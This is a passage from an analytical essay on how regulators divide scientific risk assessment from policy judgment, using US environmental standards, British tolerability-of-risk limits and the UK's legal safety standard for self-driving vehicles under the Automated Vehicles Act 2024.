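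In Wagner's account, judges reward agencies for presenting policy choices as technical findings. Courts insist on a detailed technical justification, but they defer to an agency's expertise when it says a question lies on the frontier of scientific knowledge. If the agency sets out a policy choice openly, judges may unpredictably replace it with their own. The federal road safety agency lost enough cases of this kind that it largely gave up general rules for cars and turned to recalling defective models one at a time.

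Statutes that call for science-based limits constrain agencies less than they seem to. Most allow agencies to consider cost or feasibility, and courts had read only two as forbidding it. The ozone provision was one of the two, so Wagner's best example is slightly unrepresentative. Where the law forbids officials to give the real reason, Congress shares the blame when they present the decision as science.

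An agency can also make the opposite mistake and treat a question that science could settle as a policy choice. Conrad, a lawyer for the American Chemistry Council, replied to Wagner's article in *The Reverse Science Charade* (2003). The reply calls the article one of the decade's most significant on environmental regulation, but reverses its title to describe this opposite mistake. The EPA, for example, had concluded that chloroform in drinking water was harmless below a certain dose, yet it kept a health goal of zero. In 2000, an appeals court overruled the agency for disregarding its own best science.

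### Separating assessment from management

In the early 1980s, Congress wanted to know whether regulators should be estimating risks. Critics suspected that officials adjusted the estimates to justify banning a chemical or sparing it, and some proposed giving the work to a separate body. *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) was the response from the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science.

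Its committee divided the work into risk assessment and risk management. Risk assessment establishes whether a substance causes disease, how the effect varies with dose, how many people are exposed and to how much, and how large the resulting problem is. Risk management means comparing the possible responses and choosing one, which requires value judgments about "the acceptability of risk and the reasonableness of the costs of control".

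The committee recognized that risk assessment involves policy choices, although later writers often treat its distinction between assessment and management as a line between science and values. *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, the report's opening chapter, lists 25 points at which an assessor has to choose among options when deciding whether a substance is hazardous, and 13 more when relating dose to effect. These include whether benign tumors should count as much as malignant ones and which curve should extend the results from high doses to low ones. Three models applied to the same experiment gave estimates ranging from 0.03 to 2.7 parts per billion, a ninetyfold difference, for the dose of one nitrosamine that would cause cancer in one rat in a million. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy" and noted that a scientist may see one as a matter of professional judgment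 while an official sees the same choice as a decision about how cautious to be.

The effects of these choices compound. Wagner cites an estimate for perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent, in which experts considered just two options at each of three points. The highest of the resulting risk estimates was 35,000 times the lowest.

The committee advised against moving assessment to a new body, because the main problem was missing data, which a new body would also lack. It wanted agencies to write down the basis for each choice, and it examined whether uniform guidelines could keep the choices consistent. If an agency uses the same assumptions for every chemical, its managers can't pick a cautious model for a chemical they want to ban or a lenient one for a chemical they want to allow.

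Assessors needed such protection. In the early 1980s a senior EPA scientist testified that an assistant administrator had proposed lowering her risk estimate for a fumigant on the basis of a theory she had never heard of. If an agency keeps its assessors separate from its decision-makers and publishes their reasoning, an official who dislikes a finding has to overrule it in public. Separation also helps honest officials. Belzer (2012), in *Risk Assessment, Safety Assessment, and the Estimation of Regulatory Benefits*, argues that decision-makers cannot ensure that a regulation does what they intend if they cannot tell the science in an analysis from the value judgments. For instance, if an assessor hides a safety margin in the estimate and a minister adds another, the resulting decision may be far more cautious than either of them intended.

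This is a strong case for separating the tasks. Separation keeps managers from altering findings, but it does little to keep assessors from making policy. A study of air standards that Wagner cites found that the EPA's risk assessment offices had taken over a good deal of the discretion that formally belonged to the agency's head. A decade after the 1983 report, another committee of the council listed eight basic assumptions in the EPA's cancer guidelines and found that the agency had never explained the policy behind them.

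### Bringing in the people at risk

In the 1983 scheme, the assessor's last step was to combine the estimates of dose and exposure into a statement of the overall risk. The committee called this step risk characterization and thought it needed no new scientific concepts. Officials then made the value judgments.

Thirteen years later, another committee of the council called that a misconception. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996) held that characterizing a risk involves "complex, value-laden judgments" and requires dialogue between specialists and the people affected, who may lack technical training but often know things the specialists don't. Suppose an assessor estimates the danger from a polluted river by counting the cancers expected if people eat an average amount of its fish. Families who live on what they catch can point out that the average doesn't describe them, and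 object that a count of cancers leaves out the loss of the fishery. If officials consult these families only after the assessment is finished, it will already rely on both the average and the cancer count.

The committee therefore wanted the process to start from the decision to be made, and to alternate between analysis and deliberation. It quoted an earlier review of contaminated nuclear weapons sites, which concluded that the public must help plan the process and define the scope of the assessment. This approach lets people outside the agency question the choices in an assessment while there is still time to change them.

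The committee acknowledged legitimate concerns about practicality, including the cost of covering social and ecological effects as well as health, and recommended fitting the process to the size of the decision. It had modest evidence that the approach works. It offered its examples as illustrations, and many had never been carefully evaluated, partly because nobody had defined success. The argument for involving people early is still good, but it depends more on who is entitled to make value judgments than on proof that participation leads to better limits.

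### How to recognize boundary work

Each of these institutions drew the line between science and policy in a different place, and each gained something from its choice. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn called this kind of line-drawing "boundary work" in a 1983 article on how scientists set their work apart from other pursuits, and argued that it helps them win authority and resources and keep outsiders from interfering. Sheila Jasanoff applied the idea to regulation in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of scientific advisory committees. An agency that refers a sensitive question to such a committee can move a political problem into a setting that looks objective, and Jasanoff observed that this remains one of the most politically acceptable things it can do.

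Boundary work can be honest. The 1983 committee did it openly when it defined assessment and management, and somebody has to draw the line between the two if experts and officials are to have different jobs. It therefore helps to ask who gains authority from a particular line and whether the document gives a reason for it.

Regulators' wording often made a value choice look like a technical finding. In the ozone decision, the EPA admitted that the evidence ran out, then called the judgment it used instead "scientific". In its 1978 standard for lead in the air, the agency chose 30 micrograms per deciliter as the safe level in children's blood, although its evidence supported levels up to 38 equally well. It justified the choice by "prudent health policy" and "sound principles of preventive medicine", which sound like professional rules but don't explain why 30 was prudent and 35 was not. The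 EPA was more open about another choice in the same rulemaking. When it had to decide how much of the lead problem to tackle through air pollution rather than food or paint, its proposal described the figure as a "policy choice".

If a document gives a single figure for a risk and never shows how it would change under another plausible assumption, its author has probably made a choice without saying so. Comparing it with other documents can confirm this. For example, the EPA and OSHA took different positions on the same studies of benzene workers, and American cancer guidelines changed from one administration to the next, though they cited only science.

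### Publishing the number

Sir Frank Layfield, who conducted the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's safety regulator, publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. The regulator did so in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988, revised in 1992) and extended the approach to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

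| Yearly risk of death to an individual | How the regulator treats it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances, whatever the benefits |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable only if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable, usually with no further action |

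"Reasonably practicable" has had a legal meaning since a 1949 case about a coal mine. An employer must take a precaution unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. In court, the employer has to prove that nothing more was reasonably practicable. In the benzene case, by contrast, the regulator had to prove that the risk was significant.

The American and British figures are both one in a thousand, but they cover different periods and have different consequences. OSHA applies its figure to a 45-year working life and may step in when the risk reaches that level. The British figure applies to a single year, and at that level the activity should normally stop. A British worker exposed right at the limit for 45 years would face a total risk of about 4.4%, some 44 times the level OSHA treats as significant. The practical difference is much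 smaller, because British employers must reduce the risk further if they reasonably can.

Publishing the numbers made them easier to challenge. The regulator issued the 1988 document for comment, and the 1992 revision included a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 a year for new nuclear stations. Readers could also see that the limit for workers was roughly the highest risk that people in the most dangerous ordinary jobs already faced, so it was open to the same objection as Starr's revealed preferences. The American ozone limit was harder to challenge because critics had to work through fifteen pages of medical evidence that didn't explain why the regulator chose that number.

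In practice, though, the published limits decide few cases because most British industries do much better than they require, as the regulator acknowledged in 2001. Most decisions fall in the middle band, where a company and an inspector settle whether one more precaution is worth its cost. The regulator has published a value for preventing a death, about £1 million at the time, but no fixed ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. People who live near a plant may never see the calculation. In the most prominent legal challenge to the British system, the European Commission argued that "reasonably practicable" was too lenient on employers, without addressing the numbers. It lost in the European Court of Justice in 2007.

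Readers also cannot tell from a published limit how the risk compared with it was estimated. If two plausible sets of assumptions put the yearly risk to a plant's neighbors at 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 50,000, the plant fails the public limit under the first set and meets it under the second. The neighbors can look up the limit, but they need to know the assessor's assumptions to challenge the result.

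## Who should decide how safe a driverless car must be?

British regulators had used published limits and the "reasonably practicable" test for decades before driverless cars raised the question of acceptable risk again. In 2018 a government unit, the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which recommend legal reforms but cannot make them, to review the law. Their three consultation papers drew 404 written responses, according to their report *Automated Vehicles* (2022). The first two papers dealt mainly with safety checks, legal liability and passenger services. In the third, published in December 2020, the commissions asked how safe is safe enough and who should decide.

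A 2018 Act already required the Secretary of State for Transport to list the vehicles capable of "safely driving themselves", but it did not define "safely". In the third paper, the Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart adopted a standard definition, under which a thing is safe if people judge its risks to be acceptable. They added that the people who bear the risk must accept it, which for cars means almost everyone. This definition makes the question largely political before anyone looks at the evidence. However, the developer Mobileye told the Commissions that the safest vehicle is the one that never leaves the garage, and such a definition would be hard to avoid because no useful car is free of risk.

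The Commissions also doubted that any single casualty figure could set the limit for acceptable risk. Road crashes killed 1,752 people in Great Britain in 2019, but the American death rate was almost four times the British one, so a system could be safer than American drivers and still be less safe than British ones. Motorcyclists died at a rate of almost 105 per billion miles, compared with 1.6 for people in cars. The public also reacts more strongly to some deaths than to others. When an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, public confidence seemed to suffer more than it had from the deaths of Tesla owners using driver assistance, whom people saw as taking the risk more voluntarily.

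### A minister advised by a regulator

The Commissions proposed that the Secretary of State should decide whether a vehicle was safe enough to drive itself, after taking advice from a specialist regulator. Of 82 respondents, 59 agreed, seven disagreed and 16 made other comments, according to the Scottish Law Commission's analysis.

These respondents were not a sample of the public. According to a 2021 summary by the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, manufacturers, developers and fleet operators sent 20% of the 117 responses to the paper as a whole and legal professionals sent 16%, while safety and road user groups sent 9% and private individuals 8%. The 72% majority is good evidence that people who knew the subject found the proposal acceptable, but weaker evidence that they agreed with one another, because some supporters wanted the minister to make the choice and others wanted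 to leave the minister no discretion.

The Faculty of Advocates, the professional body of Scotland's barristers, wanted politicians to decide on the public's behalf and be accountable for the result. AXA, an insurer, called the balancing of risk "unequivocally a political decision" and said an independent regulator should contribute expertise. The vehicle-testing company HORIBA MIRA thought countries should agree on how to test vehicles, but that each government should decide which results were acceptable for its own population, because traffic risks, expected benefits and willingness to accept the technology vary from place to place.

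The analysis discusses the response from the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders (SMMT) under the heading "Agreement". The SMMT expected the minister's decision to be a "mere formality" once a car had come through the approval process. The American developer Waymo asked for objective criteria that applied equally to all companies. The British developer Five AI wanted the law to set out which factors a minister could consider, how much weight each would carry and how much discretion the minister would have.

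A company that spends years building a car to meet a published test can fairly expect a minister not to reject the car for an unrelated reason. This justifies applying the criteria predictably, but somebody still has to choose them. The SMMT's own preferred standard was "a positive risk balance while avoiding unreasonable risks". Accident statistics can show whether the balance is positive, but not which of the remaining risks are unreasonable.

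The insurer Aviva, the National Physical Laboratory and Thatcham Research, the motor insurers' research center, wanted the minister to have no power to classify a system as self-driving if the regulator did not consider it so. In its *Law Commission Consultation Paper 3* (2022), the British Insurance Brokers' Association supported the proposal, given "the gravity of the decision", but similarly said that a regulator independent of government must approve the vehicle first.

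A veto of this kind would stop a minister from approving a car that experts thought dangerous. But if the regulator was too cautious, no elected person could correct the mistake or fairly take the blame for it. The law firm DAC Beachcroft suggested a milder rule, under which ministers could depart from the advice but would have to give their reasons publicly. This would provide more accountability than a veto, because Parliament and the press could question those reasons.

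Those who rejected the proposal mostly feared that a minister would be influenced by concerns other than safety. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, pointed out that the Secretary of State is one politically appointed person under conflicting pressures. It preferred a board, which might include the minister. The British Parking Association and the Institute of Highway Engineers cited smart motorways, some of which have no hard shoulder, so a driver who breaks down may have to stop in a live lane. They also doubted that an underfunded regulator could give useful advice.

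The two associations wanted driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers, and the engineers asked for at least 75% fewer casualties per kilometer. The SMMT warned against setting the standard too high. Respondents who wanted to limit the minister's role therefore disagreed widely about how safe the cars should be, and an "objective" process would still have had to adopt somebody's view on that question.

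Most of the respondents also had something at stake:

| Respondent | Who should have the last word | What it stood to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty of Advocates | Accountable politicians | Little directly, since its members could find court work under any arrangement |
| AXA | The minister, with expert advice | Insurers must compensate victims when an insured car crashes while driving itself |
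| SMMT | In effect, the approval process | Its members need approval before they can sell these cars |
| Waymo | It asked for objective criteria without rejecting a minister's decision | Equal treatment alongside established manufacturers |
| Aviva and Thatcham Research | The regulator | The cost of claims and, for Thatcham, influence over safety tests |
| National Physical Laboratory | The regulator | A larger role for measurement, which is its business |
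| British Parking Association and Institute of Highway Engineers | Someone other than the minister | Car parks and roads that would have to accommodate the vehicles |

The last column is not enough to predict each answer. The insurers AXA and Aviva faced much the same liability but disagreed about who should make the final decision.

### Three standards and the demand for a number

The next question was which of three standards was most appropriate for a driverless car: as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident (one for which the driver would be legally to blame), or safer overall than the average human driver. The third standard is the easiest to meet because the average includes people who drive while drunk, drugged, drowsy or disqualified, whereas competent and careful drivers cause very few accidents.

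| Standard | Responses (of 89) |
|---|---|
| Competent and careful driver | 22 |
| Driver who does not cause a fault accident | 5 |
| Safer than the average driver | 24 |
| None of these | 38 |

Several respondents agreed that human error contributes to most crashes but proposed different standards. Direct Line, an insurer, said it contributes to 94% of serious crashes and concluded that driverless cars should match competent and careful drivers. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers thought that any standard stricter than "safer than average" would inhibit innovation, so human error would continue to cause collisions. Momentum, a transport consultancy, cited a figure of nearly 90% and rejected any standard based on human drivers because it wanted to eliminate collisions altogether. More research on the causes of crashes would probably not have resolved the disagreement among these three.

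Developers stressed the harm that waiting could do. Allowing driverless cars too early could lead to deaths, but so could delaying them needlessly, so the two mistakes are easier to compare than when delay costs only money. Tata Consultancy Services cited research from RAND, an American research organization, which found that cars 20% better than human drivers could save over 100,000 lives in 30 years. That figure can't be for Britain, where about 53,000 people would die on the roads in 30 years at the 2019 rate. The argument still holds on a smaller scale, but only if early driverless cars are safer than the drivers they replace.

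Views differed widely on how much safer driverless cars should be. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested starting with an improvement of perhaps 5 to 10% and tightening the standard every other year. The Driverless Futures? research project cited early findings that a sizeable part of the public wanted self-driving cars to be at least a hundred times safer than conventional ones. If automated vehicles did all the driving in Britain and deaths fell in proportion, a 5% improvement on 2019 would leave about 1,660 deaths a year, the highway engineers' 75% about 440, and a hundredfold improvement about 18.

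Many respondents asked above all for a measurable standard. This gave some of the options an advantage, although it sounds neutral between strict and lenient standards. Insurers and governments already count accidents, so the average driver's accident rate can be calculated. Mobileye put it at one accident per 50,000 hours of driving and proposed that its cars should do better. The Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation also favored the average because it could be measured objectively. Nobody keeps accident statistics for competent and careful drivers as a group, and Transport for West Midlands called both of the other standards fairly subjective. Two of the few supporters of the fault-accident standard, however, chose it as the most practical to apply.

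The "average driver" is a less objective standard than it looks, because someone has to choose the country, the type of road and the vehicles, and each choice makes the standard easier or harder to meet. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission noted that Mobileye's figure was a rough calculation from American statistics. An automated bus might be safer than the average motorist but more dangerous than an ordinary bus, and a car that drives itself only on motorways would more easily meet a standard that includes rural roads. Thatcham wanted the comparison to be with a competent driver in a car with the best driver assistance on sale.

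Nobody could apply the comparison with average drivers before the cars were in wide use, either. RAND calculated that cars with a death rate 20% below the American average would have to drive 8.8 billion miles before anyone could confirm the difference from the number of deaths at the 95% confidence level. Waymo's cars had driven a little over 20 million miles by January 2020, less than a four-hundredth of that. HORIBA MIRA observed that nobody had ever compared the accident rates of railways and canals, or of aircraft and railways, before the newer system was in wide commercial use. It therefore regarded the comparison with average drivers as "a guiding philosophy" until the cars were on the road.

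In 2020 the Commissions thought a threshold worth setting only if someone could assess vehicles against it, but warned that looking only at what can be measured "might miss the point". A strict standard can still be measurable. In 2022 they suggested that one could take British accident figures and remove the deaths and injuries caused by drivers who were unlicensed, disqualified, drugged or over the alcohol limit. The remaining figures would give a benchmark closer to the competent and careful driver, although they would still include harm caused by sober people driving badly.

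### The 2022 recommendation

In January 2022 the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission maintained their view that ministers should decide how safe driverless cars must be. They wrote in their overview that the answer depends on whether the public finds the remaining risk acceptable, and that "this is a political question, best taken by ministers". The UK government later repeated that conclusion when it introduced legislation.

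The proposed role for ministers had changed, though. Under the 2020 proposal, the Secretary of State would have judged whether each vehicle was safe enough. Many respondents objected to politicians having discretion over individual vehicles, and the Faculty of Advocates had suggested that the minister should publish a standard instead. The final recommendation was that the minister should be legally required to publish a standard, which regulators would then apply. Regulators would have to "have regard" to it, so they could depart from it only for cogent and compelling reasons.

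This answers the manufacturers' best argument, since a minister could no longer reject one company's car arbitrarily, and it keeps the choice of limit with someone who answers to Parliament. The division is less clear in practice, because officials can't measure a car's accident rate before it goes on sale. Even with a published standard to guide them, they would have to judge whether the car's known but rare failures are acceptable. The Commissions gave the example of a car that can't cope with an aircraft landing on the motorway.

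The Commissions limited ministers' discretion by saying that automated driving should, at a minimum, cause fewer deaths and injuries overall than human drivers in Britain. They justified this by reporting that nobody in the review had argued that the economic or social benefits were worth an increase in road casualties. Agreement among hundreds of respondents with such different interests is a respectable basis for a minimum, but the minimum is still a value judgment. A country with worse public transport might trade some safety for mobility.

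Ministers could ask for more, and the Commissions explained why a small improvement might not satisfy the public. Society punishes people who kill by driving badly. Between 2009 and 2018, courts in England and Wales imprisoned 3,214 people for causing death or serious injury by driving. If driverless cars only had to be safer than average, some of their crashes could still resemble those of drunk drivers, and the authorities would have to treat those crashes as acceptable. The Commissions wanted regulators to investigate and learn from such crashes even when the cars met the standard overall.

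The Commissions also concluded that automated vehicles should not increase the risk to any identifiable group of road users. Motorcyclists feared that the cars could make the roads more dangerous for them even while reducing casualties overall. Transport for London pointed out that 3,147 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were killed or seriously injured in the city in 2019, compared with 575 people in cars. If automated vehicles saved 300 people in cars each year but killed 100 more pedestrians, they would pass the overall test, with 200 fewer deaths, but fail this one. Anyone who enforces this condition must therefore be willing to give up a net saving of lives for the sake of fairness.

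Equality law already required ministers to consider the effect on people with protected characteristics such as disability, age and race, but not on cyclists or motorcyclists as groups. The Commissions' condition would have covered them too. In the overview, the Commissions wrote that the standard should require it, but in the full report only that they "would expect" the standard to reflect it. Their formal recommendation on the standard's content has just one requirement, a comparison with the harm caused by human drivers in Great Britain, so pedestrians and motorcyclists would get the extra protection only if ministers or Parliament chose to add it.

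## How did ministers turn that question into a legal standard?

In August 2022, the British government proposed a safety standard for self-driving vehicles, seven months after the Law Commissions recommended that ministers publish one. It wanted the vehicles to be as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver, because that is already the legal standard for human drivers. Courts use that standard to decide whether someone has driven carelessly or dangerously.

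The government asked for views in an open question, and officials then judged whether each answer supported the proposal. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles* (2024) reports that 56% of the 66 usable answers were positive, 39% negative and 5% neutral. Support reached 73% among organizations, which implies that only about a third of individuals were in favor. Although 66 volunteers can't show what the public would accept, it is notable that none of the opponents thought the standard too strict. Some had understood it to be weaker than ministers intended, and others wanted something tougher.

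Ministers kept the standard. They argued that a higher one could stifle the technology and sacrifice early safety gains, and that the public would not accept a lower one. Both supporters and opponents of the standard had asked what its wording meant in practice. Cycling UK (2022), which campaigns for cyclists, warned that prosecutors and courts widely misunderstand and misapply the phrase. If so, a regulator that takes it from criminal law may misapply it too.

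### What the Act requires

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle that drives itself does so "safely" if it travels to an "acceptably safe standard". The legal definition of safety therefore depends on someone's judgment of what is acceptable. To guide that judgment, the Secretary of State for Transport must prepare a statement of safety principles and pay particular regard to it when assessing a vehicle.

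The Act requires the principles to aim for two results. Authorized vehicles should match or exceed the safety of careful and competent human drivers (the Act's wording is "equivalent to, or higher than"), and their use should make British roads safer overall. A fleet could achieve the first without the second. For example, if cheap driverless taxis drew passengers off trains, the extra traffic might cause more casualties overall even if each taxi drove as well as a careful human.

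Parliament kept some control over the level. Ministers must consult businesses, road users and road safety groups, and they can't authorize any vehicle until both Houses have voted for the statement. Later revisions don't need a vote in favor, and each takes effect after 40 days unless either House votes against it. If the first statement required more than "equivalent", a later minister could lower the standard to "equivalent" without winning a vote, though the Act would not allow anything lower.

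### From a phrase to ten principles

The Act left ministers to choose between "equivalent" and "higher", and to explain what either would mean. In June 2025 the department asked for help with both in its *Statement of Safety Principles call for evidence*. The department used the Highway Code and official driving standards to describe careful drivers as unimpaired, attentive, law-abiding and cautious. It described competent drivers as able to anticipate hazards and keep control in bad conditions, with a level of skill that varies with training and experience. It also described two ways to compare an automated system with a careful and competent driver. A manufacturer could model how such a driver would handle each of many situations and test its system against the model, or compare the system's overall crash rate with data on human drivers.

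The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents replied that careful human driving should be "a floor, not a ceiling". It argued that even good drivers have momentary lapses, so machines that never stop paying attention ought to do better. Industry respondents objected that a higher standard would be unrealistic, impossible to measure and inconsistent with emerging international rules.

In June 2026 the department published a draft statement for public comment in *Automated vehicles: statement of safety principles consultation* (2026). None of its ten principles contains a number. Five describe ordinary good driving: obeying traffic law, keeping control, responding to hazards, adapting to roads and weather, and behaving predictably. Others cover driving safely around vulnerable road users and emergency services, staying within the limits of the vehicle's design, and taking account of the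 territory where it operates.

The remaining principle is that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety "for all", which includes avoiding any "disproportionate increase" in risk to any group. The Law Commissions had wanted no increase for any identifiable group of road users, and the department wrote elsewhere in the consultation that overall gains should not come at any group's expense. The draft principle is looser than both. If the vehicles saved people in cars but killed more pedestrians, ministers would have to decide whether the extra deaths were disproportionate.

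The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), the transport technology association ITS UK supported the draft as a "strong and sensible foundation". The government appears not to have published a response by early December. Lightwood (2026), the roads minister, told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the final version would come before it in 2027, subject to the outcome of the consultation.

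### Why "equivalent" and not "higher"?

Ministers proposed the lowest level that the Act allows. That level is still above the average driver's, which is why the Department for Transport called it "high" in its press release, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). The department gave six main reasons for the choice, and they differ considerably in kind.

| Reason | Kind | Does it favor "equivalent" over "higher"? |
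|---|---|---|
| Careful and competent drivers are safer than the average, so vehicles that match them should reduce casualties | Empirical | No, since a higher standard should reduce casualties further once vehicles meet it |
| Waymo's cars already crash far less often than American drivers | Empirical | No, since it suggests that a higher standard may be achievable |
| Nobody has defined a higher standard or a way to measure it | Practical | Only partly, since "careful and competent" has no agreed definition either |
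| The draft UN regulation uses the same standard | Practical | Yes, if common rules are worth more than the extra safety |
| A stricter standard would delay the vehicles and their benefits | Empirical | Yes, if the delay would be long enough |
| "Equivalent" strikes an "appropriate balance" | Evaluative | Yes, but this is the choice itself |

Waymo's cars drove 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel up to January 2025, and the company found that they had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. Crashes that injured pedestrians were down by 92%, and those that injured cyclists or motorcyclists by 82%. Another study used data from Waymo to compare insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. The department acknowledged that these results come from one company in another country.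 British roads are also safer than American ones, so the same cars would probably have a smaller advantage in Britain. But the studies are good evidence that a driverless car can be much safer than the average driver, which makes it harder to argue that developers could not meet a higher standard.

"Careful and competent" is also hard to define, which weakens the complaint that nobody can define "higher". The department conceded that no clear definition emerged from the 2025 responses, and that people associated many of the same behaviors with both standards. Other authorities have been more demanding. The Dutch vehicle authority, which is working on a test for cars that keep themselves in lane, defines a careful and competent driver as someone skilled enough to start training as a driving examiner, a level few motorists would meet. A regulator can therefore raise or lower the standard a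 good deal without changing its name.

Alignment with other countries is a better reason, because a manufacturer that faces one set of tests can bring a safer car to more places sooner. The draft UN regulation requires a level of safety "at least equivalent" to a competent and careful driver's. A UN forum approved it in June 2026, and it will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, according to the notice from the United Nations (2026).

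Britain helped to write those rules, though, so British ministers were partly aligning with their own choice. On 31 May 2026 Britain also proposed how to interpret the phrase, in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), guidance from the UN commission that oversees the regulation. Under the proposal, each manufacturer should explain how it determines what a competent and careful driver would achieve, and allow for national differences. A related proposal for the same guidance would let manufacturers choose among several approaches, without presuming any is better. That makes sense while the methods are new, but it lets the company under assessment be the first to interpret the standard.

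The last two reasons depend on each other. The department expects a stricter standard to delay the vehicles, and it wants to balance protection against the safety benefits of having them sooner. Both sides consist largely of deaths and injuries, but the choice of standard still depends on how far ahead one looks. Suppose that cars built to the lower standard would save 100 lives a year from now on, while a higher standard would delay them by two years but raise the saving to 120. The higher standard would start 200 lives behind and then gain 20 a year, so it would break even 12 years from now, and the lower standard would save more lives over any shorter period.

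The department didn't estimate the length of the delay or the lives at stake on either side, so readers can't make this calculation with real figures. Even with those figures, they would have to choose how far ahead to look and whether a death that a machine causes counts the same as one it fails to prevent. The "appropriate balance" is a judgment about these questions. Ministers are entitled to make that judgment, and they said openly that they were doing so.

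They also invited the public to dispute it. The department said people did not need technical expertise to respond, and asked everyone which costs and benefits it should consider. This fits the political framing, because an official who believed that tests had revealed the right level would have little reason to ask. The timing is awkward, however, because the department named its preferred balance before it had the answers on costs and benefits that it said it would use to appraise the options.

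### Why the standard has no number

Some respondents had suggested a numerical standard, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance equal to the safest few percent of drivers. The department rejected this for several reasons. Early fleets would be too small to produce statistically significant results. Safety varies between types of road, and some police forces have had trouble with their collision records. Collision figures are also available only once vehicles are in use, which is too late to help a minister decide whether to authorize them.

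A worked example shows how serious the first problem is. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents cites official figures of 1,624 deaths on British roads in 2023. Traffic was roughly 330 billion vehicle miles, which gives about five deaths per billion miles. Suppose a driverless fleet covers n miles without a death. If its true death rate were five per billion miles, and fatal crashes happened independently of one another, the chance of such a clean record would be

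e^(−5n / 1,000,000,000).

To conclude with 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than the present average, this chance has to be 5% or less. That requires n to be about 600 million miles, a distance over which average drivers would cause three deaths. A fleet of 1,000 taxis, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would take 12 years to drive that far. A single death in that distance would raise the requirement to about 950 million miles.

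The test would also reject many good fleets. A fleet five times safer than average would still have a 45% chance of at least one death within 600 million miles. Its developer would have changed the software many times over that distance, so someone would have to decide whether the early miles still counted.

At the British rate, human drivers would cause about 0.3 deaths over the 56.7 million miles in Waymo's record, so even zero deaths over that distance would be almost no evidence about Waymo's death rate. The same test for serious injuries needs only about 35 million miles, because about 28,000 people are seriously injured on British roads each year, some 17 times as many as are killed. Near misses and minor traffic offenses, which the department calls "leading metrics", accumulate even faster.

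Less serious crashes are a reliable guide to deaths only if a driverless car's mistakes resemble a human's. With human drivers, analysts know roughly how many serious injuries occur for each death. A driverless car might avoid almost every ordinary collision but, once in several hundred million miles, fail to recognize a person lying in the road. The department warned that these vehicles may introduce different risks.

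The government's objection to a number is therefore sound for deaths, and for any decision made before the vehicles are in wide use, but it is much weaker for serious injuries after that. The Act already requires ministers to publish a yearly assessment of how the vehicles perform, and they could have attached a target to it. In January 2026 the same government set a target to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured on all roads by 65% by 2035. Without a figure set in advance for driverless vehicles, the minister writing each assessment can choose the comparison after seeing the results.

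More driving would measure a fleet's death rate more precisely, but no amount of it would settle which drivers the fleet should be compared with. Suppose that careful and competent drivers cause 2.5 deaths per billion miles (nobody has measured this), and that a fleet's rate is known beyond doubt to be four. The fleet is safer than the average driver but more dangerous than the careful one. Showing that a fleet is no worse than careful drivers would also take about 1.2 billion miles without a death, twice as many as showing that it is no worse than average drivers.

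The benchmark will also change over time. If road deaths fell by the same 65% as the government's target and traffic stayed level, average drivers would cause about 1.75 deaths per billion miles, and a car only as safe as the average driver of 2023 would be nearly three times as dangerous as the drivers around it. The Act's second aim accounts for this because it compares road safety with what it would otherwise be. For the first aim, somebody has to decide how often to update the standard for a careful driver.

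The department relies on driving behavior that examiners can test before a car goes on sale, rather than on a number. Government driving examiners and vehicle certifiers have already adapted the human driving test assessment for self-driving vehicles. The department expects vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers to be as safe as those drivers. This is an empirical assumption, and the behavior is a proxy for risk, much as a capability threshold is. An examiner who watches a person drive in traffic for 40 minutes can assume that the person will also recognize a fallen tree or a child in fancy dress. The same performance from a machine is weaker evidence that it will recognize them, so the yearly assessments are especially important.

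### When no public body has set the level

American developers have had less guidance about what level of safety to aim for. In July 2026 the federal government was still developing requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the United States supported the new UN rules. But the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that each country must put the global version into effect through its own regulatory process. Meanwhile, developers can describe their goal with two phrases from safety engineering.

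The first is "absence of unreasonable risk", which is the basis of Waymo's documented argument that its cars are safe. The international standard for the safety of car electronics defines unreasonable risk as risk that is "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". Engineers can list the ways a car might fail and estimate how often each would happen. But to call the remaining risk reasonable, they also have to judge what society's moral concepts are and which of them are valid.

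The second phrase, "positive risk balance", means that the cars cause less harm overall than the human driving they replace. Waymo uses its crash comparisons to make this kind of argument. This standard is easier to test, but it lets gains for some people offset losses to others. Suppose a fleet prevents ten deaths a year and causes one because its cars fail to recognize wheelchair users. The balance is positive, but most people would still call the risk unreasonable if the developer knew about the fault and could fix it cheaply.

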